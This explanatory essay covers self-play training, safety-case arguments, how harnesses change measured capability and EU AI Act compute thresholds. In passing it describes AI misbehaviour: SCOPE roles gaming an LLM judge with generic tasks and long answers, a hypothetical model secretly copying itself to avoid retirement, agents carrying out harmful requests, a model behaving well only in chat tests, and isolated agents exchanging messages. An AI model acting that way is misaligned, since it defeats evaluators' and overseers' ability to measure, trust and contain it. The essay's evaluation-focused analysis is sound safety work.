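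### Self-play in board games

Board games meet Schaul's conditions unusually well. He describes self-play as a typical case of self-improvement, in which the agent plays both sides and the rules decide who won. His example of mastery learned from scratch is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2018 that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from their rules alone. It repeats three steps:

1. A neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win, and a search uses these to look ahead.
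2. The program plays the moves that the search favours, against itself, until the game ends.
3. Training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the actual winner.

Looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestion, so the network can improve by imitating those moves. In chess, AlphaZero trained on 44 million of its own games. It then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs at the time, winning 155 and losing 6. Its training games contain little information beyond the rules, so the improvement came from computation. Anyone with the rules, the training code and the random numbers could in principle regenerate both the games and the trained network.

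Self-play can still leave gaps in coverage. KataGo, an open-source Go program that learned mainly by playing itself, is stronger than any human in ordinary games. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that an opponent trained to exploit KataGo won more than 97% of games against it. One of the opponent's tactics was to make KataGo form a large circular group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, apparently because too few such positions had come up in self-play.

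### Tasks made from outside documents

Most writing and research tasks have no rule that decides who won. Kwan, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, extend self-play to such tasks by giving three copies of a model different roles:

- The Challenger reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task based on it.
- The Judge, whose weights never change, reads the same article and writes a list of criteria for a good answer.
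- The Solver sees only the task, searches for information, and writes an answer, which the Judge marks against the criteria.

The Challenger's reward is highest when the Solver meets about half the criteria, so that tasks are neither trivial nor impossible. This design follows *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026), which attributes stagnation in such loops to a lack of new learnable information. Kwan and colleagues call their method "data-free", meaning only that it needs no prompts collected by others, but the loop is open because Wikipedia articles enter in every round.

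They compared the method with training on about 9,000 prompts that other researchers had assembled. An OpenAI model outside the loop marked the answers. The average scores on eight tests of open-ended tasks, such as research reports, planning and creative writing, were:

| Model | Before training | After three rounds of SCOPE | After training on collected prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.4 | 34.8 | 33.4 |
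| Qwen3-8B | 37.7 | 43.1 | 41.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 30.7 | 38.5 | 39.0 |

Scores on questions with short factual answers also rose, by 7.8 to 13.8 points, although the models had not trained on such questions.

Access to documents was not enough. When Kwan and colleagues stopped training the Challenger after the first round, its tasks became too easy for the Solver, and Qwen3-8B reached only 40.5. The Judge is a language model, not a sound checker like Lean, and the other two roles learned to exploit it. Without a check that tasks were about the source article, the Challenger wrote increasingly generic tasks, and the score fell to 37.4. Without a length penalty, the Solver wrote increasingly long answers, which the Judge tended to prefer, and the score fell to 32.8. Both scores are below the model's 37.7 before any training, as Schaul's feedback condition predicts when an agent can exploit its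 score.

The tests allowed the models to search, so higher scores don't show that the weights now hold more facts about the world. Kwan and colleagues combined the searches of one version of Qwen3-8B with the answer-writing of another to see which skill had improved. On questions that require linking several facts, better searching added 3.6 points and better use of the results added 0.9. On simpler questions, better searching added 0.6 and better use of the results added 2.7.

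## Safety tests of a model and claims about the deployed system

Kwan and colleagues' scores describe each model together with a search tool. Which system a score describes matters more when developers test for dangerous abilities. Before a release, a company might report that its model failed to carry out a cyberattack. Like a physical law, such a claim rules out an outcome without requiring knowledge of how the model works inside. But no theorem supports the claim, which rests on failed attempts with particular prompts, tools and software.

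### The inability argument

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or simply doesn't steal (trustworthiness), or if a credible security company vouches for its safety (deference).

An inability argument claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power and no restrictions. The claim therefore covers any tools that somebody might later attach to the model, but the evidence covers only the tools that the testers tried. The argument has three main steps:

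1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, lists the ways in which users or the AI system itself could cause the catastrophe.
2. For each way, the red team designs a safe proxy task that a system capable of the real thing should be able to do.
3. The developers train the model further on human demonstrations of the proxy task, and it still fails.

In one of the examples, the danger is an AI system that earns enough money online to survive and copy itself. The proxy task is to set up an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, using a browser. A system that failed at this might still earn money some other way, so one such task would prove little. The three steps also depend on assumptions about everything around the model:

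| What could change the result | What the argument assumes | How this can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and further training | The extra training brings out any ability the model has | The model could do the task by a method that the demonstrations don't show |
| Tools and harness | The red team's software is nearly as good as an attacker's | Someone builds better software after the test |
| Time | The model keeps failing for as long as it is in use | It learns from its conversations, or someone modifies it |

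Clymer and colleagues write that researchers don't yet understand well when the first assumption holds. They also expect that a red team will usually miss the best harness for a given task. Developers must therefore argue that the red team is close enough to real attackers and that better software would not make the model dangerous.

Even with a fixed harness, a few failed attempts are weak evidence that a model can't do a task. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 78% chance of failing 25 times in a row, but it would succeed about ten times if users made 1,000 attempts.

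Clymer and colleagues think inability arguments, which are meant to show that a system can't cause unacceptable harm, could be strong, but they expect them to stop working as models improve. A system that could automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would probably have some dangerous abilities. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), early safety cases will probably rely on inability, but later ones will need arguments that capable systems won't use their abilities to cause unacceptable harm.

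### How much a model gains without retraining

An early attempt to measure what tools and prompts add came from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They converted each improvement into the extra training computation that would have had the same effect. Suppose a model trained with C operations gets a higher score once it has a calculator, and that reaching this score without the calculator would have taken C′ operations. Then

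gain = C′ / C

Researchers trained Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It did better than GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train, so on these tests, learning to use tools helped Toolformer more than a 20-fold increase in training computation would have. Teaching it to use the tools took about 0.1% of its original training computation.

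Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. The additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If training computation grows fivefold a year, as Sheffield and colleagues assumed in their projection, a gain of 5 equals one year of growth and a gain of 20 equals nearly two.

Davidson and colleagues took their scores from other papers rather than running experiments, and they had little confidence in any single estimate. Many of the gains were also narrow. A calculator helps with arithmetic but not with writing, for example, whereas more training tends to help with everything. A narrow gain can still matter for safety if it is in a dangerous area, and they give the example of connecting a model to robotic equipment for making chemicals.

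### One model with two scores

A result from September 2026 shows how much the harness matters for a current model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, created by the ARC Prize Foundation. People can solve all of them, and a model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's scores with two harnesses:

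| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

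The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are for the same model on the same games, and ARC Prize published them together. The difference is therefore between two systems that share the same weights, and does not show progress over time. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs also took less time and used fewer tokens.

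ARC Prize states that the Standard harness supplies all the information needed to solve each game. The adapter's advantage was that Astra kept more of its own earlier work. With the Standard harness, Astra had to reconstruct any earlier work missing from its notes. Khan and Lipizzi's models could not reconstruct the trip requirements, because only the user knew them.

Measuring progress requires keeping the harness the same. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW reports that many outlets, including itself, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which mixes a change of model with a change of harness.

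Sol also improves with a different harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment on the public games, a different set from the one used for the scores above. Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI sells access to these features and benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

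ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and predicting the patrols' movements. ARC Prize regards these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

The right score to use depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* labels results by harness. A safety test needs the highest score an attacker could reach, since attackers can choose their own software. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with a limit of 80%, Astra would have stayed below the limit with one harness and exceeded it with the other. A model that fails without tools may also succeed with them. For example,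 models that could not list every move of the Tower of Hanoi wrote a program that could.

### Asking a model what it would do

A harness may change what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. Researchers often test such tendencies with a questionnaire, which describes a situation and asks the model to choose an action or judge one. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that these answers are a poor guide to how an agent built on the same model will behave. They identify four differences:

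- **Inputs.** A questionnaire gives a short description that highlights the morally relevant facts. An agent receives a long stream of messages, files and web pages, and has to notice which facts matter.
- **Outputs.** The model in a questionnaire usually picks from a few prepared options. An agent can combine many small steps, each of which may look harmless.
- **Continual interaction.** A questionnaire usually ends after one answer, while an agent sees the results of its actions and adjusts.
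- **Internal processing.** A harness prompts the model to plan, gives it memory and breaks up its tasks, so it may reason differently about the same situation.

One example is a model that might copy itself to avoid being replaced. In the questionnaire, the model reads that the company will retire it tomorrow and that it could secretly make a copy of itself, and it is asked whether it would. The corresponding agent sees colleagues discussing lunch, a fire-safety policy, an email praising a new version of the model and a file about deployment, but nobody tells it that it faces a choice.

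The most direct evidence comes from studies that compared the same models with and without a harness. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that models which usually refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. Kumar and colleagues found the same for browser agents. After MacDiarmid and colleagues applied standard safety training to a misaligned model, it behaved well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

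Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also cite large gains in ability from harnesses. On Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle, one harness raised a model's success rate from about 7% to 74%. On a set of machine-learning competitions, another raised the share of solutions that beat the median human's from 13.6% to 59.1%. These results show that a harness can change what a model achieves, but they don't show whether it makes the model more willing to cause harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary and the question remains open.

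They accept that a good questionnaire may be valid for a model used only for chat. For agents, they recommend tests in realistic environments and with several harnesses, because outside companies can build a model into software that the model's developer never sees. They also suggest checking the tests by training a model to have a known bad tendency and seeing whether each test detects it. A test that misses it in most harnesses is not measuring that tendency.

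### Models and systems in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. The Act places some duties on the company that provides the model, whatever others build with it.

Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including evaluating the models for serious risks and reporting serious incidents. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A lower threshold of 10²³ operations helps determine whether a model that generates text, speech, images or video counts as general-purpose. The Commission calls training computation an "imperfect proxy" for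 generality and capability, but chose it because it combines model size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily.

*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a summary on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that a provider can contest the presumption, and that the count for a small model derived from a larger one includes the compute used to train the larger one. A developer therefore can't avoid the threshold by training a small copy of a large model.

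The count does not include computation at the time of use. Astra's training total is the same in both harnesses, although its best scores in the two differ by 37 percentage points. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and then uses another 1% to teach it to use tools. The total rises only to 4.04 × 10²⁴, which is still below the threshold. If the tools help on some tasks as much as five times the training computation would, the model performs on those tasks like one trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold.

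The threshold is still useful. Davidson and colleagues note that many improvements of this kind work only once a model is large enough, so training computation gives some indication of what a harness could add. The Commission can also use other criteria to designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The 10²⁵ figure is a simple way to decide which companies have to evaluate their models, but a total below it is not evidence that a system is safe.

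The division between models and systems also affects which regulator supervises them. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and systems built by the same company as the model. National authorities oversee most other systems. If one company provides a model and another builds an agent with it, the AI Office usually oversees the model and a national authority oversees the agent. The first company's evaluation may not cover the tools that the second one adds.

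The AI Office's enforcement powers over model providers began on 2 August 2026. In late August it sent its first formal requests for information, some about independent evaluations of models and monitoring after release. According to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*, the rules for high-risk AI systems will not apply until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems that are part of regulated products.

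### Margins, retests and tools that don't exist yet

Evaluators can make a test harder to outgrow by training the model on the task and giving it good tools. This makes the result more informative, but it still gives only a minimum:

best score in the tests ≤ best score with any harness

More testing can only raise the lower bound on what a system can do. Test scores don't set an upper bound, and nobody can test a model with tools that don't exist yet. By contrast, an upper bound on a model's opaque serial depth follows from its design and holds whatever the prompt.

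Clymer and colleagues propose a margin of safety, in which developers test easier versions of the dangerous task as well as the task itself. If the model fails even at a much easier version, a modest improvement in the harness is unlikely to make it dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest a similar "safety buffer", in which protective measures start at a capability level below the one considered hazardous.

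Setting a margin requires estimating how much tools could add, but not predicting which tools people will use. Past gains can inform that estimate, but future gains could be larger. Davidson and colleagues note that people can combine several improvements, and they don't know how large the total gain could be. Raw scores can also be misleading about how far a model is from a limit. At the low reasoning setting, Astra scored 17.5% with the Standard harness, which looks far below a limit of 80%, but 98.0% with the adapter.

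Another answer is to limit how long a result counts. Clymer and colleagues tie each safety case to a deployment window, after which regulators would reassess the system. During the window, auditors would look for evidence against the safety case and could revoke the system's certification. Developers could also watch for better harnesses and repeat the tests when one appears.

Retesting helps only if the developer can withdraw a model that fails. It can't do that once others have the weights, so a company that publishes them must leave a margin wide enough for whatever people later build around the model.

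A developer who can't show a wide margin can make a control argument instead. The developer then draws the system boundary around both the model and its restrictions, such as software that monitors its output or a sandbox that limits its access to the outside world. The argument can hold even if the model is capable of causing harm, provided that neither the model nor its users can get around the restrictions. The weights must also be secure, because someone who stole them could run the model without the restrictions.

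Isolation can fail even on the developer's own computers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes a July 2026 evaluation in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged tens of thousands of messages and files. Evaluators who assume a system is isolated therefore need to check that it is.
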